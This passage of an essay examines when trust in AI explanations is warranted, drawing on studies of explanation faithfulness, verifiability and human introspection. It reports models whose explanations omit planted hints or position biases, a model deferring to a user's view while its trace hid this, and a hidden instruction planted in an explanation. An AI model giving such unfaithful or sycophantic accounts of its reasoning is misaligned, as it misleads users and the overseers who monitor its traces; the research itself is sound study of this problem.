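When people and the AI had the same information, people agreed with the AI 88.7% of the time without seeing its reasoning, 90.0% with a shorter version of the reasoning and 90.7% with a longer one. Of these two increases, only the one for the longer version was statistically significant. When people also had the personality rating, agreement was 77.3% without reasoning, 81.3% with the shorter version and 81.7% with the longer one.

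The personality rating improved accuracy less for people who saw reasoning. Accuracy rose by 18.2 points without reasoning, 16.2 with the shorter version and 15.0 with the longer one. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning made people trust the AI too much and neglect what they already knew.

Their evidence for greater agreement is convincing, but the smaller improvement is harder to interpret. The researchers also report that seeing reasoning made people modestly more accurate in the first half, when relying on the AI was a good strategy. A group that starts out more accurate can improve less and still end up equally accurate, so the smaller improvement doesn't by itself show that reasoning made the later decisions worse.

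The experiment shows how an explanation could be faithful and still lead people to rely on the AI too much. A faithful explanation would have mentioned only education and experience, because those were the only ratings the model had. Participants could have compared it with their own information and noticed that something important was missing. They had already been told this, yet they agreed with the AI more often when they saw its reasoning.

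### Why the results conflict

Traces may have helped people identify right answers in Palod and colleagues' study, but the larger study by Fernandes and colleagues found no benefit from summaries. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, false explanations clearly made people believe more false headlines. These findings are compatible, because an explanation can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it contains something that differs between the two and readers notice the difference.

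Whether an explanation contains visible signs of an error depends partly on the task. A long trace for a physics problem may include a failed calculation or a point where the model reverses an earlier conclusion. A short reason for believing a headline is usually just another claim that the reader can't check either.

But an answer can be right even when its explanation has a visible flaw. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, had 68 people check factual answers that came with either a sound or a flawed rationale. In their example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed rationale places Miami in California but still correctly concludes that it is not on the West Coast. People accepted 94% of answers with sound rationales and 86% of those with flawed ones.

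Sun and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people use rationales to decide how far to trust an answer. But the answer was right with either rationale in the example, and apparently throughout the study. Participants who rejected it because of the flaw were therefore mistaken, though their suspicion was reasonable. The study shows that people respond to obvious errors in an explanation, but not that this helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. It also cannot show whether having a rationale is better than having none, because every participant received one.

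Expertise may also matter. Palod and colleagues asked participants before each answer whether they knew how to solve the problem. Among those who said they knew the answer, judgement accuracy was 80.0% with the answer alone and 63.6% with the trace. Among those who said they could not solve it, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone and 58.9% with the trace. Perhaps a trace distracts people who can already check the answer but gives others some basis for judging it. However, each figure comes from only part of a group's roughly 200 judgements, so a larger study is needed to confirm the pattern.

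Even people who could spot a problem may not read the explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on this second step. In one explanation, the researchers had hidden an instruction to choose the opposite of the AI's suggestion, and 87% of the people who saw it did not follow it.

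That figure understates how much people read in general. The instruction appeared on the easiest task, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read further. Across the study, people took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. They also took about four times as long with a written explanation as with none. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people read closely when they expect to learn something. In ordinary chatbot use, people often have no answer of their own, so they may have no disagreement to prompt closer reading.

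How often the AI is right also affects which explanation looks best. Palod and colleagues and Fernandes and colleagues both used questions that the AI got wrong half the time. This makes overreliance easier to measure, but the AI's error rate is probably far lower on most everyday questions. If the AI were right 90% of the time and acceptance rates stayed the same as in Palod and colleagues' study, people would judge about 71% of answers correctly with the one-sided argument and 66% with arguments for and against. This reverses the order found in the study because rejecting right answers would now be the more common mistake. In practice, people who found that a system was usually right would probably accept more of its answers, and anyone who accepted all of them would be correct 90% of the time without reading an explanation.

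## What would make trust in an explanation warranted?

Suppose someone accepts every answer from a system that is right 90% of the time, and an update then makes it right only half the time. They would keep accepting every answer, because their trust never depended on the system's accuracy.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) calls a system trustworthy with respect to a "contract", a particular thing that someone trusts it to do, if it can do that thing. Trust is warranted if this capability causes it, so that changing the capability would change the trust. The paper suggests measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse, and then measuring their trust again. The amount of change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

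A polished interface can lead to unwarranted trust. A company with a large budget can afford both a good interface and an accurate model, so the two often occur together. But someone who trusts the model because of the interface would trust it just as much if the model got worse. Their trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent and always works well for them.

A clear explanation can play the same role as the interface. Suppose a tax chatbot is right 95% of the time. Ana trusts it because its explanations are easy to follow. Ben has checked 40 of its answers against official guidance and found 38 correct. Both are about 95% confident in the next answer. If the company had used a cheaper model that wrote equally well but was right only 60% of the time, Ben would have found about 24 correct answers and trusted it much less, while Ana would have been just as confident.

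Ana's confidence matches the chatbot's average accuracy, but it isn't warranted, and it doesn't help her pick out the 5% of answers that are wrong. Jacovi and colleagues show how an explanation could help with that. A credit-scoring model might be right half the time overall, but 80% of the time for salaried applicants and 20% for an equal number of self-employed ones. A loan officer can use an explanation that reveals this pattern to decide which scores to trust, even though it doesn't make the model more accurate.

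The definition needs refining. It requires that changing the system could *in theory* change the trust, and almost any trust meets that requirement if the change is drastic enough. Even Ana would lose confidence if the chatbot started producing gibberish. A more useful test is whether trust would change in response to likely failures, such as a fluent explanation for a wrong answer.

### The argument from missing grounding

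Jacovi and colleagues distinguish trust based on a system's reasoning, which they call intrinsic, from trust based on its behaviour, which they call extrinsic. A patient might trust a doctor because she cites respectable studies, or because her past diagnoses were correct. For an explanation to produce warranted intrinsic trust, the user has to understand the model's true reasoning and find that it matches their idea of good reasoning. The main argument against trusting ungrounded explanations starts from this requirement:

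1. Trust that a user gains through an explanation depends on the process behind the answer only if the explanation does.
2. An explanation that is not causally grounded does not depend on that process.
3. So trust gained through such an explanation does not depend on the process either.

The first premise is hard to deny as long as the explanation is the user's only source of information about the process, but someone who has read a faithfulness study of the same model has another source. The second premise follows from the definition of causal grounding, so the dispute is about which explanations it covers. The second premise fits Claude 3.5 Haiku's reply about carrying in 36 + 59 well, but fits reasoning traces less well because they often mention the hints that changed an answer. When an explanation is partially grounded, the argument applies only to differences in the process that leave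 the text unchanged.

The conclusion affects the three things a user may be trusting differently. It directly undermines trust in the explanation, because a user who believes, even correctly, that the model carried a one would have believed it whatever method the model used.

The lack of causal grounding also undermines trust that the system is transparent, because the explanation would read the same whether or not something odd had influenced the answer.

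Trust in the answer is different, because an explanation can depend on the answer without depending on the process that produced it. A model that sees only a question and someone else's answer will argue differently if that answer is 95 than if it is 96. If wrong answers are harder to defend, a convincing argument is some evidence that the answer is right. A lack of causal grounding therefore does not show that trust in the answer is unwarranted.

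### How far should a convincing explanation raise belief?

Bayes' rule gives the amount. Let $R$ mean that the answer is right and $E$ that it comes with an explanation the reader finds convincing. Then

$$P(R \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(E \mid R)\,P(R) + P(E \mid \text{not } R)\,P(\text{not } R)}$$

Suppose a system is right 70% of the time, and it gives convincing explanations for 90% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 885 will have a convincing explanation, and of those, 630 will be right and 255 wrong. A reader who finds an explanation convincing should therefore be about 71% confident in the answer, which is only about one percentage point more than without the explanation.

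Now suppose that convincing explanations accompany only 40% of the wrong answers. Then 120 wrong answers have a convincing explanation, and the reader should be 84% confident.

Explanations for right answers are convincing equally often in both cases. But a convincing explanation is only 1.06 times as likely to accompany a right answer as a wrong one in the first case, compared with 2.25 times in the second, and this ratio determines how much the explanation should raise a reader's confidence. A reader who comes away 90% confident would be justified only if convincing explanations accompanied no more than about 23% of wrong answers.

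Unconvincing explanations can be more informative than convincing ones. In the first case, an answer without a convincing explanation is right about 61% of the time, and in the second only 28% of the time. A product that makes every explanation sound convincing therefore removes a useful warning. If developers train a model to write explanations that people like, and the shares of right and wrong answers with convincing explanations both rise towards 100%, the explanations will no longer help users judge whether an answer is right.

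In Palod and colleagues' exam study, people found the reasoning trace helpful for 62% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. At those rates, if a system is right 70% of the time, a trace that seems helpful should raise confidence in its answer to about 74%, or less if people's judgments of the answers influenced their ratings of the traces.

Few users know either rate for the products they use, and many don't know how often the system is right. Someone who is 84% confident because the explanation sounded good may have the right level of confidence, but they would have been equally confident in the first case.

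### Is a track record enough?

Some philosophers think that people can be justified in believing an opaque system's output without an explanation. According to Alvin Goldman's *process reliabilism*, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applies this to computer simulations, which often involve more steps than anyone could check. It argues that scientists are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, even though nobody can follow how it produced them.

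Durán and Formanek add a requirement that ordinary reliabilism lacks. A researcher who relies on some method to show that a simulation is reliable must be able to give reasons for trusting that method. They list four sources of support:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements.
- *Robustness.* Different models give the same result. In their example, researchers compared two simulations of epidemics in Italy, one that represented individual people and one that divided the population into geographical cells.
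- *A history of successes and failures.*
- *Expert knowledge*, which they consider weak by itself.

Chatbots can have a track record, and developers can compare a chatbot's answers with known ones. Verification is harder to apply to chatbots, because nobody has written down the equations a model should solve when it answers a question about, say, a lease.

The most familiar argument for trusting results without an explanation comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. London argued in 2019 that opaque AI systems are not radically different from much of routine medical practice, and that careful testing matters more than explanation. *Putting explainable AI in context* contrasts this view with those of its critics. Grote and Berens worry that systems that detect only correlations could damage patients' trust in doctors, while Rudin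 argues that an interpretable system could in principle replace any inexplicable one. If Rudin is right, hospitals may not have to choose between accuracy and explanation, but they would still need to test the interpretable system.

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) take a position similar to London's. They want qualified experts to test AI systems and certify their performance, instead of relying on explanations generated after the fact.

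A good score can also mislead. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a neural network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to classify over 1,850 identity photos as showing criminals or non-criminals. Its score of 0.954 is the chance that it ranks a random criminal's photo above a random non-criminal's, though Durán reads it as the share of photos classified correctly. This error doesn't affect his main point, which is that the score does not justify judging someone a criminal from their face, since reliability also depends on sound scientific practice and on how a system would perform across a suitable range of cases.

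A reliabilist can accept this without asking for an explanation of each output. A high score on one collection of photos shows only that the network works on similar photos. Jacovi and colleagues likewise require, for extrinsic trust, that the test cases resemble the cases in which people will use the system. For example, a chatbot's record on exam questions is weak support for its advice about a lease.

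Ana's trust also seems warranted under reliabilism, because her beliefs about tax come from a reliable process, a chatbot that is right 95% of the time. But whether the process is reliable depends on how one describes it, which philosophers call the generality problem. "Believing what this chatbot says" is 95% reliable, but "believing whatever comes with a clear explanation" more accurately describes what Ana is doing and is probably much less reliable. The second description brings reliabilism close to Jacovi and colleagues' definition, because it takes into account what Ana would have believed if the chatbot had been worse.

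On either description, a track record of correct answers can support trust in the answer but not in the explanation. Answering tax questions correctly and correctly reporting one's own reasons are separate abilities, and each needs its own record. Ben can check the chatbot's answers against official guidance, but he cannot check its account of how it reached them. Only researchers who can run the model repeatedly or look inside it can build a track record for its explanations, and their results so far are mixed.

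### Taking a machine's word

People also learn a great deal by being told, especially about other people's reasons, which listeners can rarely check and usually accept. If a chatbot's explanation counts as testimony, perhaps users are warranted in accepting it in the same way.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's outputs give people no reason to believe them unless someone accepts responsibility for them. They start from Brandom's view that asserting a claim means taking responsibility for it. They argue that machines cannot be responsible for what they do, because nobody could make sense of punishing a machine or of a machine feeling remorse, and that machines therefore cannot assert anything.

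Other philosophers are less strict. According to *AI assertion*, an entity can assert things only if its outputs have the function of describing something and the agents it deals with can sanction it. Models without fine-tuning fail the first requirement. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis, recommends treating an AI as if it were a human testifier where that helps answer questions about its place in social epistemology.

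The last step of Sparrow and Flenady's argument goes too far, even if they are right that machines cannot testify. Tree rings assert nothing and nobody takes responsibility for them, but they are good evidence of a tree's age because they depend on it. A chatbot's output could be evidence in the same way.

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) sets two conditions for treating a machine's statement about itself as evidence of what it reports. The statement must be about the machine that produced it, and it must be connected to the state it reports. An explanation that is not causally grounded does not meet the second condition. The same condition applies to people. What a speaker says about the weather is evidence only if the weather is one of the reasons she said it.

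Šekrst applied these conditions to what small language models say about being conscious. She tracked such statements in about 90,000 generated texts, across 66 stages of initial training and three later stages. The standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the large body of text used in initial training, but common in the small set of example dialogues that developers chose for later training. She concludes that both denials and claims of consciousness are evidence of what the developers put in the training data, not of whether the model is conscious.

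Her models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and she did not study explanations of answers. But the symmetry should carry over to such explanations. To warrant trust, a model's admission that a hint influenced its answer would need the same connection to the process that produced the answer as a claim to have worked it out properly. People may be tempted to trust the admission more because it sounds candid.

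The reply about carrying fits this analysis well. People who write "I carried the one" are usually describing something they did, and others can question them about it. The model learned the sentence from such people. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) describes language models as inheriting the artefacts of testimony but not the standing of a testifier. Here, the model picked up the wording without its usual connection to how the speaker did the sum.

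On Sparrow and Flenady's view, a company could take responsibility in the model's place, but the company would have to make clear what it was vouching for. For instance, Anthropic's assurance about its reasoning summaries covers how well the summary matches the reasoning trace, but not how well the trace matches the model's computation.

### Believing without a reason for doubt

Many philosophers, going back to Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century, hold that we are justified in believing what people tell us unless we have a reason for doubt. For example, most people would say that you are justified in following a stranger's directions to the station if nothing seems wrong, even though you don't know whether the stranger is reliable. On this view, a chatbot user who has no reason for doubt might be justified in believing an explanation without checking it.

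The principle is appealing because few users could check how a model reached its answer. But this kind of justification is *defeasible*, meaning that new information can remove it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that the same is true of justification from a track record.

New information can defeat a belief by showing that it is false, as when you see the station in the opposite direction. It can also remove the support for a belief while leaving open whether it is true. If you learn that the stranger gives everyone the same directions, wherever they want to go, the station could still be that way, but the stranger's word is no longer a reason to think so.

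Learning that a type of explanation is not causally grounded removes a reason to trust such explanations without showing that any particular one is false. For example, reading about the 36 + 59 experiment doesn't tell a user how the model multiplied two other numbers yesterday, but the user can no longer rely on the model's description of its method. They may still trust the answer, because they can check it with a calculator.

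Reasoning traces can still warrant some trust, even though they often omit what influenced an answer. Suppose an improper influence decides 10% of a model's answers, and traces never mention one that wasn't there. If traces mention 70% of these influences, roughly the overall rate in Young's study by the strictest scoring method, then a trace that mentions none lowers the probability of such an influence from 10% to about 3%. If they mention only 25%, as Chen and colleagues found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the probability falls to just under 8%. How much a trace that mentions no improper influence should reassure a user therefore depends on the model and the type of influence.

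A user who has never heard of any of this is still justified by default in trusting the explanation. Their trust is unwarranted by Jacovi and colleagues' definition, though, because they would have trusted the explanation just as much if the system had worked differently. Both can be true because justification depends on whether the user has been reasonable, while warrant depends on whether their trust is connected to what the system does. For example, it would be unfair to blame someone for believing a panel labelled "thinking", even if the panel is inaccurate.

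A doctor who uses an AI system's stated reasons to decide on treatment should find out whether those reasons are reliable, while someone asking for a recipe has no such duty. The usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes helps neither of them much, because most readers will take it as a warning about the answers rather than about the explanations. A user could believe the notice and still think that the explanation correctly reports how the chatbot reached a mistaken answer.

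### Where explanation runs out

Even a perfectly honest explainer will sometimes fail. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, model explanation as a search for common ground. The explainer goes through the concepts it knows, looking for one that the listener shares and from which it can build a path to the new idea. If the explainer knows $N_R$ concepts, all linked to one another, and the listener shares $N_K$ of them, the average number of attempts is

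$$E(T) = \frac{N_R}{N_K + 1}$$

With 1,000 concepts, the search takes 500 attempts on average if the listener shares one of them, 100 if they share nine, and 10 if they share 99. Truong and colleagues infer that explanation becomes much easier above a critical mass of shared knowledge, but the formula has no such threshold, because each additional shared concept helps less than the one before.

Neither the explainer nor the listener knows in advance how many concepts they share, and each failed attempt at an explanation suggests that they share fewer than they had hoped. Suppose ten concepts remain to be tried, and the listener is equally likely to share five of them or none. The first attempt has a 25% chance of success. If it fails, the second has about a 19% chance, and if that fails too, the third has about an 11% chance. If each attempt takes time, it can be rational to give up even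 though common ground exists. The listener must then either do without the information or trust the explainer instead of relying on an explanation.

The model concerns explaining why a claim is acceptable, not how a system arrived at it, and it assumes an honest explainer. It shows that people will sometimes have to trust systems they don't understand. To judge whether a particular system deserves that trust, they need other evidence, such as a record of correct answers on similar questions.

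Truong and colleagues consider this substitution especially dangerous with language models, which can produce a compelling but spurious explanation when a genuine one is unavailable. Users who get a spurious explanation think they understand the answer, so they have less reason to look for a track record than users who get no explanation and know they are taking the answer on trust.

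## Can an explanation that is not causally grounded still be good evidence?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether 8,633 is a prime number. The chatbot answers that it is not, because 89 × 97 = 8,633. The user can confirm this with one multiplication. Without the explanation, they would have to try dividing 8,633 by each prime up to its square root, about 93. There are 24 of these, and only the last, 89, divides it exactly. The multiplication proves the answer whether the model searched for the factors, memorised them or guessed.

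Now suppose the user asks about 8,641, and the chatbot answers that it is prime because none of those 24 primes divides it. This is also correct, but to check it the user has to do all 24 divisions, which is as much work as solving the problem. A user who skips the divisions has to trust the chatbot.

### Explanations that readers can check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it helps them check the AI's answer. They consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. They compiled 29 results from earlier experiments and asked whether people working with an AI did better than either alone. In five cases the explanation made the answer easy to check, and people with the AI did better in all five. They did not do better in 21 of the other 24. In the remaining three, it was unclear whether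 the explanations helped, because people did as well when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores.

This pattern fits the theory but isn't an independent test of it, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. The five tasks also differed from the others in ways besides how easy the answers were to check.

The reasoning behind the theory is still convincing. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right 10% of the time. A person who, working alone, is right 80% of the time can still benefit from it if the explanations show for certain when the AI is right. They accept the correct 10% and do the rest themselves, which raises their accuracy to 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

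A check may cover only part of the conclusion. Running a program shows only that it works on the inputs someone tried. If a chatbot quotes a lease clause that allows subletting, the user can confirm that the clause is there but could still miss a later clause that withdraws the permission. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI names the nearest of a maze's three exits and draws a path to it. The user can easily see that the path is valid, but not that the other exits are further away. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest path to each exit would solve this. It would help, but the user would still have to trust that the paths drawn are the shortest.

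Some answers can't be checked when people need them. For instance, no explanation can prove that a prisoner will reoffend after release, because that depends partly on events that haven't happened yet.

When a user checks an explanation, their trust in the answer can be warranted even if the explanation is not causally grounded. Suppose a model says that 8,633 is the product of 89 and 97. The user can multiply the two numbers to check. A worse model would more often give factors with the wrong product, and the user would notice. But the check warrants trust only in that answer. It is not evidence of how the model found the factors, or of whether its next answer will be right.

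### Predicting the model's other answers

An explanation can also help people predict how a model would answer altered versions of a question, a property called *counterfactual simulatability*. If a model's explanation for ruling out heart disease is the patient's age, a doctor might expect a different answer for a patient of another age.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). In one example, GPT-4 answered that a BLT (a bacon sandwich) is hard to get in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

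On yes-or-no questions like these, people used GPT-4's explanations to predict its answers to altered versions of the questions. They were right 81.1% of the time with reasoning traces and 83.9% with post-hoc explanations, counting only the altered questions for which the explanation implied an answer. How plausible people found an explanation was almost unrelated to how well it predicted the model's answers (correlation 0.012). The study had no comparison group without explanations, so it is unclear how many of the correct predictions were due to the explanations.

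Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added that comparison. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions based on real datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to quit. For each question they found another case in the same dataset that differed in at most two details, giving 7,000 pairs in total. Five other language models then predicted the first model's answer to the second case, once with its explanation of the first answer and once without. If $A$ is the share of correct predictions, the measure is

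$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

If predictions were right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, explanations would have provided a third of the possible improvement. Explanations from all 18 models helped on average, providing 11% to 37% of the possible improvement, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy.

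Some explanations were worse than none. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving and killing four women. It chose not to swerve and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

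### Is successful prediction a sign of grounding?

In a summary on the discussion forum LessWrong, Mayne and colleagues argue that researchers should value an explanation's faithfulness whether or not the explanation helped produce the answer. As models improve, they will be able to do more of their reasoning before writing anything, so their written explanations will less often contribute to the answer.

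This is a good reason to value explanations that are not causally *used*, but such explanations can still be causally *grounded*, like the loan program's printed reason. The argument therefore doesn't justify accepting explanations that would have been the same whatever the model had done.

Successful prediction also doesn't show that an explanation is causally grounded. Someone who believed Claude 3.5 Haiku's reply that it used carrying would correctly predict its answers to most other two-digit sums, because carrying and the model's actual method usually give the same answer. The prediction would fail only on sums where the two methods give different answers.

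Mayne and colleagues tested this possibility by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. (They counted Google's Gemma and Gemini as separate families.) The replacement could not depend on how the first model had reached its answer.

| Models whose answers were predicted | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation |
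|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations consistently improved predictions of its behavior more than other models' explanations did, which Mayne and colleagues interpret as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But other models' explanations provided between 88% and 95% of the same gain, so most of the predictive value did not require access to the model that gave the answer. This is probably because models trained on similar text weigh age, cholesterol or income in similar ways, so one model's reasons often fit another's decision.

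The remaining advantage, of about 2 to 4 percentage points, is better evidence of grounding, but it doesn't show that models observe their own reasoning. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that models may instead have learned facts about themselves during training. For example, a model that generally gives a lot of weight to age might have learned to mention age in its explanations. Those explanations would depend on the model's general tendency, but they wouldn't reveal when something unusual had decided a particular case.

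A failed prediction doesn't always mean that the explanation was unfaithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers to the same question, and that faithfulness tests need to allow for this. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even a predictor who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would reach a normalised gain of only 78%. The measured gain was 36%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

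### Can people make these predictions?

Mayne and colleagues used language models as predictors, and the same explanations may help people less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. People were right 61.4% of the time without GPT-4's explanations and 63.4% with them. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

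The two-point improvement could easily be due to chance. With 700 predictions in each condition, a rough 95% interval runs from −3 to +7 points. By Mayne and colleagues' measure, the improvement is a normalised gain of about 5%, although their study used different models and questions. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time.

Participants' comments suggest that they predicted GPT-4's answers well when an explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. They sometimes did worse when the explanation contained a persuasive detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. For example, one participant reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

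Language models that made the same kind of prediction improved by about 15 to 31 points on average, depending on the model. They could decline to guess, so part of that improvement may come from guessing more often. On the questions people answered, the models agreed with people's predictions only about 60% of the time. Large gains for language models are therefore weak evidence that an explanation will help a human user.

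### Training models to write predictive explanations

If useful explanations are ones that allow good predictions, developers could train models to write them. Hase and Potts (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* by rewarding reasoning traces that helped a second model predict the first model's answer to an altered question. When a trace failed, they had the model rewrite it and trained the model on the successful rewrites.

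In one set of experiments, researchers planted a hint in the question, such as the user's opinion, and the altered question left it out. A trace could therefore succeed only by mentioning the hint when it had changed the answer and not attributing the answer to it when it hadn't. Training raised a combined score for these two abilities by about 35 points. On one set of logic questions, the share of influential hints that the second model could detect from the trace rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

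In one example, the question is whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut, and the user suggests that it was no big deal. In its trace before training, the model argued for the user's view. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, then wrote that it would change its answer to match the user's opinion. The model deferred to the user as much as before, but a reader could now see this in the trace.

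This result is good evidence of grounding, unlike most of the gain in Mayne and colleagues' study, because a trace that mentions a hint only when the hint changed the answer depends on at least one fact about how the model reached that answer. The improvement also extended to hints that Hase and Potts had left out of training.

The improvement did not extend much further. For hints that argued against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect, the combined score rose only from 53% to 57%. On altered questions without planted hints, predictions improved by about 2 points, and on two of the four question sets even that improvement came from more consistent answers rather than better traces. Training on one kind of alteration did not help with the other. A developer who reports that training has made a model's explanations more faithful should therefore specify which influences the tests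 covered.

### Explanations as useful simplifications

Scientists often learn from descriptions they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, but it predicts the air pressure in a tyre well because it includes temperature, volume and the amount of gas, which matter most. According to Barez and colleagues, the philosopher Will Fleisher has argued that an idealised model of an AI system may similarly be enough for meaningful understanding. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) also proposes relaxing the requirement that explanations be true, which he considers impossible to meet for many machine-learning systems. He recommends simpler models that approximate these systems.

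The pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues shows how a simplified explanation can help. The researchers' rule that people with long lifespans should claim later ignores much of what the task's calculator takes into account, but lifespan does affect the calculator's answer. Participants who read explanations like this one earned significantly more bonus money in the later test than those who read empty explanations or none.

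However, a simplification is safe only if its user knows where it stops working. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) defends explanations that don't fully capture a model's behaviour, provided that people know where and how the explanations depart from it. Engineers know, for example, that the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate at very high pressures. A chatbot's explanation doesn't come with a similar statement of its limits, and users can't work them out from the text.

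In Mayne and colleagues' breast-cancer questions, the severity of the tumour had the largest effect on the models' answers, and explanations were no more likely than usual to be highly misleading when that detail changed. But they were 1.83 times as likely to be highly misleading when the change was to whether the patient had received radiation therapy. The explanations were a reasonable guide to the effect of severity but a poor guide to the effect of radiation therapy, and a doctor reading them would have had no way to tell which effect they described reliably.

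A simplification must also keep the factors that made the difference, as Barez and colleagues require. Otherwise almost any false account could pass as a simplification. The reply about carrying describes a different method, not a simpler version of the model's own.

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) distinguishes weakly understanding a system, by learning how its inputs and outputs tend to go together, from being able to explain why it gave a particular output. Post-hoc explanations can support the weaker kind of understanding but not the stronger. For example, a bank manager might learn from many explanations that a credit model usually favours stable employment. This could help the manager anticipate the model's decisions, but it would not establish why the model rejected a particular applicant.

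### When the question is about influence

A good argument for a decision is not enough when people need to know what influenced it. Suppose an AI hiring tool rejects a woman, and its explanation is that she has three years of experience and the job calls for five. The employer can check both facts, and they support the rejection. But if the tool would have accepted a man with three years of experience, her gender decided the outcome. The explanation contains no false statement about her or the job, but it is unfaithful because it omits her gender.

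A misleading reason can cause further harm. If a lender's system rejects someone because of their postcode but gives low income as the reason, the applicant may spend a year raising their income and then be rejected again.

Conflicts of interest cause a similar problem. Suppose a shop's chatbot recommends a washing machine because the shop has instructed it to favour that brand. Every feature it lists may be real, and the customer can check them all, but the customer can't see which better machines the chatbot left out. The instruction would not matter if the listed features proved that the machine was the best choice, just as an author's bias doesn't make a valid proof invalid. But most recommendations depend on weighing incomplete evidence, so it matters how that evidence was selected. A planted hint can bias an argument in the same way.

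Explanations that help people predict a model's answers are more useful here, because they can lead to testable claims. If the tool did not consider gender, as its explanation implies, it should make the same decision when only the gender changes. In Mayne and colleagues' questions about income, highly misleading explanations were about equally common whether or not the person's sex or race changed. This is mildly reassuring about explanations on average, but it doesn't rule out cases like GPT-5.2's decision to swerve. An employer who wants to know whether gender affected a particular rejection would have to change the gender on the application and run the tool again, ideally several times because its answers can vary. The result would be evidence about the influence of gender even if the tool had given no explanation.

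Developers value reasoning traces as warning signs even when the traces are incomplete, and Hase and Potts note that automated monitors now scan them for possible safety problems. But a rejected applicant usually sees one explanation and cannot run the tool again.

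## Are people's own explanations any better?

If a manager, rather than a hiring tool, had rejected the applicant, she would still have received only one explanation. The manager might sincerely cite her three years of experience without knowing that her gender had mattered. Psychologists have often found that people misreport why they acted, yet most of us keep asking for reasons and usually believe them. According to the *parity objection*, it is therefore inconsistent to distrust an AI's explanation because it misreports what produced the answer.

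The objection relies on two claims: that human explanations fail in the same way, and that it is reasonable to trust them anyway.

### When people misreport their reasons

The best-known evidence for the first claim is a survey of shoppers described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). Interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. The models in Turpin and colleagues' experiment similarly chose an option because of its position, but their explanations cited its content.

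Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, rather than by remembering how they made it. Knit, sheerness and weave sound like reasons for liking stockings, but their position on a table does not.

If that is right, an outsider should be able to explain a choice as well as the person who made it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read an application for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, such as the applicant's attractiveness and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated her, then reported how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people guessed how such details would affect someone's ratings, without reading the application.

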